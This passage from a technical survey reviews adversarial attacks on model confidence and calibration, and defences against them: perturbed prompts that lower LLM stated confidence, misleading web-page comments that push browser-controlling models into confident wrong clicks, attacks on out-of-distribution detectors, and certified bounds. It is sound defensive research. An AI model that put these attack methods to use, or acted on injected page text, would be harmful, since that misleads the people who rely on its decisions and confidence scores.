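Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how small changes to a prompt affect the confidence a model states. They used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with questions about medicine, common misconceptions and general reasoning, and collected the confidence in four ways: directly, after reasoning, step by step, or as an average over several attempts. In one kind of attack, they searched for synonyms, typing errors or small rearrangements in the question that lowered the stated confidence. In another, they added a sequence of words to the system prompt,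 which holds the operator's standing instructions, so that it could affect every later question.

Averaged over both models and all settings, an attack based on synonyms lowered the stated confidence on 29% of questions, by 18.5 points on those questions and 5.8 points overall. An attack that also swapped or deleted words affected 42.5% of questions and lowered confidence by 7.6 points overall. The worst attacks in the study reduced average confidence by up to 30%, and most of the defences tested either didn't help or made the problem worse.

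The attacks changed the answers as well. The synonym attack changed 22% of the answers that had been right and 35% of those that had been wrong, and the attack that could delete words changed 42% and 74%, respectively. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since deleting a word can alter what a question means. The attacks only tried to lower confidence, and language models are often overconfident, so a lower number could sometimes be more accurate. The study is good evidence that stated confidence is unstable, but it doesn't show that an attacker can control the confidence without changing the answers. The models tested are also several generations old.

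Three papers from 2026 report experiments, none involving an attacker, that suggest why a model's confidence is so easy to change. *Wired for Overconfidence* found that a model's stated confidence depends on the answer it has committed to, but hardly on whether that answer is correct. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, suppressing certain phrases in the reasoning changed the confidence estimates, but every model tested remained overconfident. *Reasoning Shift* reports that the average confidence score models gave the same piece of reasoning changed with the surrounding context.

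### Confident answers to misleading web pages

Some newer models return a choice and a probability without writing out any reasoning. They are fast enough to control a web browser, and software can act on their probabilities. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them: two versions of TypeSafe AI's Jev, OpenAI's Luna Decisions and Microsoft Decision-1.

They built 1,440 simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers on a page and clicking the right button. Each page also had a comment from an outsider. In one altered version, the comment stated a false result. In another, it gave a false interpretation of the numbers, which implied the wrong result. The numbers, the task and the buttons stayed the same.

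| Model | Page | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | Clean | 94.8% | 93.0% | 2.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | False result | 36.8% | 83.4% | 47.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | False interpretation | 36.6% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| Jev 1.14 | Clean | 96.5% | 95.4% | 1.7% |
| Jev 1.14 | False result | 80.5% | 86.5% | 6.9% |
| Jev 1.14 | False interpretation | 27.2% | 79.9% | 52.8% |
| Luna Decisions | Clean | 79.0% | 76.6% | 3.4% |
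| Luna Decisions | False result | 33.8% | 79.4% | 45.7% |
| Luna Decisions | False interpretation | 45.0% | 54.8% | 11.8% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | Clean | 93.6% | 90.4% | 3.3% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | False result | 43.0% | 89.3% | 46.9% |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | False interpretation | 40.4% | 79.0% | 38.6% |

Averaged over the models, ECE rose from 2.6% on clean pages to 36.7% with a false result and 36.1% with a false interpretation. The injected text changed most of the answers, so these attacks don't affect confidence alone. Calibration worsened because confidence stayed high while accuracy fell. For Jev 1.13, a false result cut accuracy by 58 points and average confidence by 10.

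A confidence threshold would therefore have caught few of the mistakes. On tasks that Jev 1.13 had solved on the clean page, a false result led to 838 wrong choices, and 631 of them had a confidence of at least 0.8. Raising the threshold sometimes increased the error rate among the remaining answers. Thresholds worked better in two of the eight combinations of model and attack: Jev 1.14 with a false result, and Luna Decisions with a false interpretation. In both, most of the new mistakes had a confidence below 0.8. Jev's developer had trained it to give calibrated probabilities, and its probabilities were calibrated on clean pages but not on pages with misleading text.

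The model was much more accurate when it could reason briefly before answering. On 48 of the tasks, Luna Decisions answered 29% of the altered pages correctly. GPT-6 Luna, which has the same underlying model but can reason first, answered 83% correctly after an average of about 30 tokens of reasoning. With an instruction to weigh outside claims cautiously, Luna Decisions got 39% right and GPT-6 Luna got 96%, while the average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds. Reasoning accounts for only part of this gain. Without the cautious instruction, the attack succeeded 61% of the time on Luna Decisions, 35% on GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, and 17% with a little reasoning, so more than half of the improvement came with the change of interface.

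### Who would gain, and would anyone notice?

Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that grants loans to the applicants it is most confident will repay. Someone who wanted to bankrupt the lender could raise its confidence in applicants who will default. The lender's overall accuracy would stay the same, because the attack changes no predictions, but it would lend to people who won't repay. Lowering confidence can also cause losses. Emde and colleagues note that a lender that overestimates its risks will set uncompetitive prices, and a fraud team that must review every doubtful case by hand will work more slowly.

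Monitoring accuracy can't reveal such an attack, no matter how many true labels are available. Average confidence is easier to track because it requires no labels, and a crude attack would often change it noticeably. When Obadinma and colleagues lowered the ResNet-50's confidence on CIFAR-100, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.47. But an attacker who knows the true labels could swap high and low confidences, as in the four predictions at the start, and leave the average unchanged.

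To notice that exchange, the operator would have to measure the accuracy of the confident answers separately. In the example, accuracy at a confidence of 0.7 or more falls from 100% to 67%. This check needs true labels, which may come late, since a lender can wait years to learn whether a loan will default. It also works only if the attack affects a sizeable share of the inputs, because one fraudster who alters one account would barely change any average.

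An attacker may be able to exploit calibration monitoring. Emde and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems may withdraw a model when its calibration looks abnormal. Someone who wants the system out of service, such as a competitor, could then make its calibration look abnormal without causing any wrong labels.

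## Can a classifier be trained to doubt attacked and unfamiliar inputs?

Most of the networks in the previous sections were not taught when to be unsure. Ordinary training rewards confidence in each example's recorded label, and adversarial training extends this to every altered copy within the perturbation budget. A more direct approach is to train on inputs that should get low confidence, with equal probabilities for all classes as their target. A threshold can then reject these inputs, so the network doesn't need to label them correctly.

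### Confidence that fades with distance

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to attacked images. Their method, CCAT, works as follows:

1. For half of each batch, use PGD to find the change $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that gives the highest probability to any wrong class.
2. Set a training target that fades from the correct label towards equal probabilities as the change gets larger:

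$$\tilde y_k = \lambda(\delta)\, y_k + \frac{1-\lambda(\delta)}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \Bigl(1 - \min\bigl(1, \|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\bigr)\Bigr)^{\rho}$$

3. Train on these images together with the other half of the batch, which stays unaltered and keeps its ordinary labels.
4. After training, choose a confidence threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified clean images, and reject every input below it.

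The attack in step 1 differs from the usual one, which lowers the probability of the correct class. If the first of three classes is correct, the usual attack would rank the output (0, 0.5, 0.5) above (0.3, 0.7, 0). But a confidence threshold of 0.6 would reject (0, 0.5, 0.5) and accept (0.3, 0.7, 0).

Stutz and colleagues set $\rho$ to 10, so the target quickly approaches equal probabilities for all classes as the perturbation grows. At half the budget, $\lambda$ is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. With ten classes, the target is then 0.101 for the correct class and 0.0999 for each of the others. At a tenth of the budget, the target for the correct class is 0.41. Their budget for colour photographs was 0.03, just under 8/255, so changing the colour values by one step out of 255 lowers the correct class's target to 0.32.

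They expected this low confidence to extend to changes larger than any in training. Standard adversarial training trains the network to be fully confident up to the limit of the perturbation budget, and an attacker can often find a confident mistake just beyond it.

Despite its name, CCAT gives up calibration in the usual sense on altered images to make them easy to reject. A photograph altered by half the budget still shows the same object, so a network that labels it correctly with a confidence of 0.101 is badly underconfident.

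Stutz and colleagues also proved that their targets can avoid a conflict between adversarial training and accuracy. Suppose the data contain only two inputs, 0 in the first class and $\varepsilon$ in the second, and 70% of the examples are at 0. An attacker can turn either input into the other. If half of each batch is attacked during adversarial training, 70% of the labels at each point are for the first class. The best output is therefore 0.7 for the first class at both points, and the network misclassifies every example at $\varepsilon$.

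With CCAT, the attacked examples arrive with the target (0.5, 0.5). The best probability for the correct class is then 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 at 0 and 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 at $\varepsilon$, so both labels are right. In general, if a share $p_0$ of the data is at 0, the error of adversarial training is the smaller of $p_0$ and $1-p_0$. The error of CCAT is zero if

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) < \min\left\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\, \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right\}.$$

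The formula in step 2 always satisfies this condition, because it gives $\lambda(\varepsilon) = 0$. The example concerns only accuracy on clean data. No classifier could withstand an attack that turns one real example into another, but photographs of different classes are probably much further apart than the usual budgets.

### Robust error on seen and unseen attacks

To measure robustness with rejection, Stutz and colleagues count an image as an error if some change within the budget gives it a wrong label with enough confidence to pass the threshold. They divide the number of errors by the number of images that can pass the threshold, either unaltered or after an allowed change. Suppose 100 clean images all pass. An attack then turns 30 into confident mistakes, causes 60 to be rejected and fails on the other 10. The robust error is 30%, because rejections don't count as errors.

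The table compares CCAT with standard adversarial training. Both methods trained on half clean and half attacked images, using only the attack in the first row, and both could reject inputs.

| Attack | House numbers, adversarial training | House numbers, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each colour value, up to 0.03 | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
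| Each colour value, up to 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean length, up to 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of all changes, up to 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Up to 10 pixels, changed freely | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Border of 3 pixels, changed freely | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

On house numbers, CCAT did better than adversarial training against every attack. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly worse against the attack used in training and barely better when the budget doubled. It did much better there against kinds of change not seen in training, although its robust error was still above 50% for three of the four. On handwritten digits, CCAT's robust error was higher at the training budget of 0.3 (7.4%, versus 1.7% for adversarial training) but much lower at 0.4 (11.9% versus 100%).

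TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training, had a robust error of only 43.5% on CIFAR-10 against the attack used in training. Its error rose to 70.9% against changes limited by Euclidean length, compared with 52.2% for CCAT. The comparison isn't quite fair to CCAT, because the TRADES network had about ten times as many weights.

CCAT also gave low confidence to inputs that weren't photographs. Stutz and colleagues started from random noise images and searched near each one for an image that would pass the threshold. They succeeded for 75% of the noise images with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but for none with CCAT on CIFAR-10 or the other two datasets.

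Stutz and colleagues ran an unusually thorough set of attacks, using seven kinds with up to 50 random restarts and keeping the most damaging result for each image. Combining results this way raised the measured error much more for CCAT than for adversarial training. On house numbers, CCAT's robust error rose from 23.6% under the most damaging single run to 39.1% under the combined attacks, while that of adversarial training rose from 52.1% to 56.0%.

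Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT is harder to attack. But the gap also means that CCAT's true robust error could be well above the measured one, because if each new run finds many mistakes that the others missed, further runs would probably find more. A network trained to give equal probabilities has an almost flat output over much of the region around an image, so a gradient attack often has little gradient to follow.

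### What does rejection cost?

Besides about 1% of the clean images that the network would have classified correctly, the threshold rejects some of its mistakes. These are the errors on clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Training | Without rejection | Among accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 7.4% |
| Adversarial | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| CCAT | 10.1% | 6.7% |

CCAT was less accurate than ordinary training when no images were rejected, but more accurate when rejection was allowed. These figures imply that it rejected roughly 4.6% of all clean images, made up of about 0.9% that it had classified correctly and 3.7% that it had misclassified. The threshold therefore removed over a third of its mistakes. Rejecting 2% or 5% of the correctly classified images instead of 1% lowered robust errors only slightly.

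On blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the error among accepted images was 8.5% for CCAT and 12.3% for ordinary training. These figures don't show how many images each network rejected, and a network can lower this error by rejecting more images, including some it would have classified correctly.

The larger problem arises when the attacker wants a rejection. Since CCAT trains the network to assign low confidence to altered images, an attacker can easily get a clear photograph rejected by altering it. The robust error does not count such attacks. Leaving them out is reasonable if a person can handle the rejected cases, but not for a car that must respond to a stop sign.

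### Low confidence on outlier images and noise

The same idea applies to unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, adds a large and varied collection of unrelated images to the training data. The loss on each of these outliers is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the network's output:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

With ten classes, this is 2.30 if the output is uniform and 4.15 if one class gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each.

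Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, compared outlier exposure with ordinary training. They used confidence as the detection score and averaged the results over six collections of unfamiliar images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 91.6% to 98.5%. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 52% to 4%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 71.9% to 87.7%.

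The benefit depends on the choice of outliers. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, measured how well CIFAR-10 networks detected CIFAR-100 images. The AUROC was 90.0% without outliers, 91.1% with outliers from OpenImages and 96.1% with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Both CIFAR datasets came from 80 Million Tiny Images, so those outliers closely resembled the test images.

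Hein and colleagues developed two similar methods at about the same time but used artificial noise, which requires no assumption about what unfamiliar photographs will look like. They made half the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by choosing pixels at random, then blurred them all and restored the contrast. The simpler method, CEDA, lowers the network's highest class probability on each noise image. The other, adversarial confidence-enhancing training (ACET), first uses PGD to search near each noise image for the point with the highest confidence, then lowers the confidence there.

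The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks. The attack on noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and the attack on test images by up to 0.1.

| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
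| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Attacked noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Attacked test images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |

CEDA and ACET both lowered confidence on plain noise to the minimum of 0.1, but only ACET kept it low under attack. Neither method reduced accuracy. The error on clean test images was 8.87% with either ordinary training or CEDA, and 8.44% with ACET.

Training on noise lowered the networks' confidence on house numbers but had no effect on CIFAR-100 images or classrooms, perhaps because these look more like the training photographs. ACET also lowered the average confidence on attacked test images, although it does not train on such images. The drop was too small to detect attacks, since confidence separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 51%.

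ACET can't prevent the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts far from the data, but it can move that overconfidence further out. In the earlier test with scaled-up noise, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

### When the attacker targets the detector

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data*, by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), distinguishes two goals. The first is a single method that handles both attacks on the classifier and unfamiliar inputs. The second is a detector that can still tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones when someone has altered either kind to look like the other. Good results on unaltered unfamiliar images are no evidence that a detector meets the second goal.

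Chen and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to illustrate the two ways to attack a detector. An attacker could alter an image of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier labels it a stop sign. The attacker could also alter an image of a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the car doesn't stop.

An attacker who can both lower a familiar image's margin and raise an unfamiliar one's needs only half as large an effect on each image to reverse their ranking. Suppose the familiar image has a margin of 3, the unfamiliar one has a margin of 1, and the attacker can shift any margin by 1.2. Lowering the familiar image's margin gives 1.8 against 1, and raising the unfamiliar image's margin gives 3 against 2.2, so the familiar image still ranks higher after either attack alone. Together, the two attacks give 1.8 against 2.2, which reverses the ranking.

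Chen and colleagues attacked both kinds of image with a budget of just 1/255. Their own method, ALOE, trains on attacked familiar images with their correct labels and on attacked outliers with a uniform target. The table gives the AUROC with and without an attack:

| Training and detection score | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
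| Ordinary, confidence | 91.6% | 10.3% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 88.5% | 32.5% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 98.5% | 25.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
| Adversarial, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial, clean outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% |

Outlier exposure had the best AUROC on clean images, but the attack reduced its AUROC far below that of random guessing. Adding outliers to adversarial training helped, and attacking those outliers during training helped further. *HALO* (2025) supports this with a two-dimensional toy problem, arguing that a detector needs training on attacked examples of both familiar data and outliers.

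Despite an AUROC of 91.3%, ALOE accepted 54% of attacked unfamiliar images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

Training on outliers did little to help networks reject ordinary adversarial examples, which are meant to change the predicted label. At thresholds that rejected 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, outlier exposure rejected 12% of these examples and ALOE rejected 9%. Chen and colleagues consider it correct not to reject them, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a familiar class. CCAT is designed to reject the same photograph. The better choice depends on whether the classifier can reliably label altered images, and at the usual limits on perturbation size it often can't.

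### Larger budgets and better attacks

A budget of 1/255 is small. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) retrained and tested several defences at a budget of 8/255. They also proposed a detector, ATD, a separate network that sorts inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. It works on features from an adversarially trained classifier and learns from attacked familiar images, attacked outliers and artificial features that a generator produces to fool it.

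The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight unfamiliar collections. ATOM selects which outliers to train on and attacks them, but doesn't attack familiar images.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| Adversarial training, confidence | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
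| ALOE, confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The two detectors that did best without an attack did worst when both kinds of image were attacked, and only ATD exceeded 41.5% under that attack. ALOE did much worse than in Chen and colleagues' tests, even without an attack. The larger training budget is a likely reason, though the outliers and test collections also differed.

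Azizmalayeri and colleagues also showed why some defences had looked robust. The original tests of one defence, OSAD, measured detection on images altered to fool the classifier, a mistake that adaptive testing is meant to prevent. OSAD's AUROC was 81.3% under that kind of attack and 54.4% when the attack targeted the detection score.

Even an attack on the right score can fail if it follows the gradient from a poor starting point. Training on attacked outliers flattens the network's output around them, and the gradient there can be exactly zero. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several versions of PGD with a gradient-free attack. They also started from many points, including a lower-contrast version of the image.

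They tested published networks trained with ATOM and with a version of ACET that uses outlier photographs instead of noise. ATOM's inventors, who had trained both, had reported near-perfect AUROCs at 8/255. Meinke and colleagues allowed a budget of only 0.01, about a third as large, and altered only the unfamiliar images. These are the ranges over four unfamiliar collections:

| Method | Familiar data | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked |
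|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | CIFAR-10 | 93.7–99.7% | 8.6–40.0% |
| ACET | CIFAR-10 | 91.2–99.9% | 80.5–98.3% |
| ATOM | CIFAR-100 | 64.3–98.5% | 0.2–15.0% |
| ACET | CIFAR-100 | 79.8–96.0% | 0.0–2.1% |

Three of the four networks had almost no robustness. The exception was ACET on CIFAR-10, but when Meinke and colleagues retrained both methods with a different architecture and different outliers, the new ACET network's AUROC under attack was below 5% on three of the four collections. The retrained ATOM network for CIFAR-100 did better than the published one, with an AUROC under attack of 50 to 81%, but its accuracy was only 68.3%, compared with 77.4% for ordinary training. The robustness these methods produce can evidently vary greatly from one training run to another.

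These results also cast some doubt on ATD. In Azizmalayeri and colleagues' tests, ATOM kept an AUROC of 72.8% on CIFAR-100 when the unfamiliar images were attacked at 8/255. Meinke and colleagues reduced it to at most 15% with a third of that budget. The gap may exist because the two groups tested different networks, or because the first attack, 100 steps of PGD from a single starting point, missed many changes that would have succeeded. Azizmalayeri and colleagues used the same attack on ATD. They also tried examples transferred from other networks, which ATD mostly resisted, but transfer is a weaker test.

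### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some later work still trains on attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines adversarial training with a method for smoothing the loss, and reports that training on one attack, Jitter, also helped against others.

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, instead add a detector, ROSS, to a finished network. It makes 25 copies of an image with different random noise, computes an ordinary detection score for each, and takes the median $S$ and the typical distance from the median, $\sigma$. It assumes that scores for familiar images vary less. If $S$ is above a threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of familiar images exceed, the final score is

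$$\tau + (S-\tau)\left(1 + \frac{0.05}{\sigma}\right).$$

Otherwise it is $S$. The excess over the threshold is multiplied by 6 for an image with $\sigma = 0.01$ and by 2 for one with $\sigma = 0.05$.

Stoica and colleagues tested one attack that lowers the detection score and another that raises it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using confidence as the score gave AUROCs of 28% and 4%. ROSS raised these to 52% and 53%, and its best version reached 59% against both. That is a large improvement on detectors whose rankings an attacker can reverse, but only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, every version was worse than guessing, at 38 to 45%.

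Even these figures may overstate performance against an attacker who knows the defence, because the attacks in the main comparison followed the gradient of the original score, not the gradient of the median over noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues expect that adversarially trained defences such as ALOE and ATOM may still do better against stronger attacks, but Meinke and colleagues' results give little reason to expect this of ATOM.

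## What can be guaranteed about confidence under attack?

When an attack fails to corrupt a classifier's confidence, a better attack might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for every attack within a stated budget. Researchers first certified the predicted labels of large networks, then extended the proofs to the confidence of a single prediction, to averages over a test set and to sets of labels.

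### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can turn any classifier into one with a provable guarantee. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value of an image, runs the classifier on the result, repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

Suppose the classifier labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who changes the image by a Euclidean length of $R$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with all the "cat" copies on one side. Even then, the share of votes for "cat" after the attack is

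$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$. "Cat" therefore keeps its majority for every change shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, which is called the certified radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is 0.06 for a 60% vote, 0.32 for a 90% vote and 0.58 for a 99% vote.

These radii are small. On a 32-by-32 colour image, a perturbation of length 0.32 can change every colour value by about 1.5/255. On a 224-by-224 photograph, which has 49 times as many values, the same length allows a change of only about 0.2/255 per value.

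The true share $p$ has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses a small first sample to guess the winning label and a larger second one to find a lower limit for that label's share. With 100,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, that limit is 0.99993 even if every copy gets the same label. The radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ therefore can't exceed about 0.95. The guarantee applies to the winner of the vote, which may differ from the label the original network gives the image without noise.

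### From a fixed label to a bounded confidence

A copy that the network labels "cat" with a confidence of 0.51 counts as much in the vote as one it labels with 0.99, so an image can have a large certified radius even when the network is unsure about every copy. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) found that, for smoothed networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the certified radius had very little correlation with confidence. Many ImageNet photographs had a large radius but low confidence.

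They therefore averaged the probabilities over the noisy copies instead of counting votes. The formula for votes also works for averages. With an average probability of 0.90 for "cat", $\sigma = 0.25$ and $R = 0.1$, the average after any allowed attack lies between 0.81 and 0.95.

A tighter bound uses the whole distribution of probabilities. Choose thresholds $s_1 < \dots < s_n$, set $s_0 = 0$, and let $p_j$ be the share of copies on which the probability of "cat" is at least $s_j$. The average after the attack is then at least

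$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - s_{j-1})\,\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_j) - R/\sigma\bigr).$$

The table compares the two lower bounds for the same $\sigma$ and $R$:

| Probability of "cat" on the noisy copies | Average | Bound from the average | Bound from the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 90% of them, 0 on the rest | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 on half, 0.85 on half | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.55 on all of them | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

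The first row is the worst case that the simpler bound assumes. In the last row, the classifier gives every copy the same probability, so shifting the cloud can't lower the average. Estimating the shares from 100,000 copies loses a little accuracy, which reduces the 0.88 in the second row to about 0.87.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues warn that their method doesn't guarantee calibration. If a network is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.90, a proof that the confidence will stay above 0.87 doesn't make the network more accurate.

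### A worst case for the Brier score

To bound calibration, one has to compare the certified confidences with the true labels over a whole test set. Emde and colleagues, whose attacks on calibration appeared earlier, did this for the Brier score. Suppose that every label in the test set has a certificate, so an attacker can change only the confidences, and that prediction $i$ has a confidence between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The score is worst when each right prediction has its lowest possible confidence and each wrong one its highest:

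$$\mathrm{BS}_{\max} = \frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\Bigr]$$

For example, a classifier might make a correct prediction with confidence 0.9 and a wrong one with confidence 0.6. Under attack, the first confidence is bounded between 0.7 and 0.97, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. The Brier score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185 without an attack and at most (0.3² + 0.8²)/2 = 0.365 under attack.

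On ImageNet, networks smoothed with little noise had the best (lowest) certified scores for very small input changes, but their scores roughly doubled at a radius of 0.25. Networks smoothed with more noise started with worse scores, which rose by less than half.

At each radius, Emde and colleagues included only the predictions whose labels they could certify at that radius, which limits the result. The certified score leaves out the images whose labels an attacker could most easily change, and it leaves out more of them as the radius grows.

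### Why calibration error is harder to bound

Each prediction contributes separately to the Brier score, so its worst confidence doesn't depend on the others. In ECE, errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin, and a small change in confidence can move a prediction to a different bin. The table uses the same two predictions and bins of width 0.2, each including its upper edge:

| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction | Brier score | ECE |
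|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.185 | 0.35 |
| Worst case for the Brier score | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.365 | 0.25 |
| Close to the worst case for ECE | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.338 | 0.495 |

The attack that most damages the Brier score improves ECE because it puts both predictions into one bin, where their errors partly cancel. To damage ECE most, the attacker instead keeps the correct prediction just above the edge of the bin.

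There are up to $15^{2000}$ ways to assign 2,000 predictions to 15 bins. Emde and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For every prediction and bin, one variable records whether the prediction goes into that bin, and another gives the confidence it would have there. That confidence must lie within both the bin's range and the prediction's certified bounds.

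Their solver alternates between adjusting the confidences and the assignments. It finishes within minutes but may miss the true maximum. If it does, the result understates the worst case, which a certificate must not do. The bounds on the individual confidences can instead make the result too high, because a real attack may not be able to reach them. The result could therefore be above or below the true worst case, and Emde and colleagues call it an approximate certificate. The solver did find larger errors than two simpler methods, by up to about 0.2 compared with gradient ascent on a smoothed version of ECE.

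They also used calibration attacks in adversarial training. The table gives the approximate worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10 after ordinary adversarial training for smoothed networks, and after fine-tuning on attacks that increase either the Brier score or the calibration error. Certified accuracy is the share of images whose predicted label is both correct and certified.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary attacks | Brier attacks | Calibration-error attacks |
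|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

Fine-tuning helped at the larger radii, but the remaining limits on calibration error are too high to be of much use. At a radius of 0.5, which corresponds to about 2.3/255 per colour value on these images, even the best network might have an ECE of 41% under attack. The table also reports the best of many fine-tuned versions, which makes the new methods look somewhat better than they are, although further training on ordinary attacks didn't achieve the same calibration. On ImageNet, the gains were only 1 to 2%.

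### Is an estimated slope a proof?

Smoothing needs thousands of runs per image. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a much cheaper bound for medical images, which applies to each confidence bin separately and leaves the network unchanged. They start from a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that changing the input by a length of $R$ never changes the confidence by more than $LR$. For a bin with clean accuracy $\hat A$ and average confidence $\hat P$, their limit on the gap between accuracy and confidence under attack is

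$$|\hat A - \hat P| + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m}} + LR.$$

The middle term allows for sampling error, where $m$ is the number of predictions in the bin and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error, here 5%. With 100 predictions, this term is 0.136. If the clean gap is 0.05, $L$ is 0.5 and $R$ is 0.1, the limit is about 0.24. The limit applies only to predictions far enough from the edges of the bin that, given $L$, no allowed change can move them out of it.

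Fillioux and colleagues estimate $L$ from the slope of the confidence at the unaltered image. The slope may be much steeper a short distance away, so this is not a proof, though much of it would be if $L$ were a true Lipschitz constant. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 5, which an attacker can lower by 50 per unit of distance. The confidence is 0.993 and its slope is 0.33, so the formula predicts a change of at most 0.03 for $R = 0.1$. But an attack of that size can lower the margin to zero and the confidence to 0.50, a change of 0.49. The estimate is worst for very confident predictions, because the softmax is almost flat there.

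The sampling term has a related weakness because it covers only the difference between accuracy in the sample and accuracy on similar clean images, not the accuracy lost when an attack changes predicted labels. A true Lipschitz constant would solve this for bins above 0.5, since a class that keeps more than half the probability remains the predicted label. An estimated constant doesn't, because the attack in the example moves the prediction to the decision boundary.

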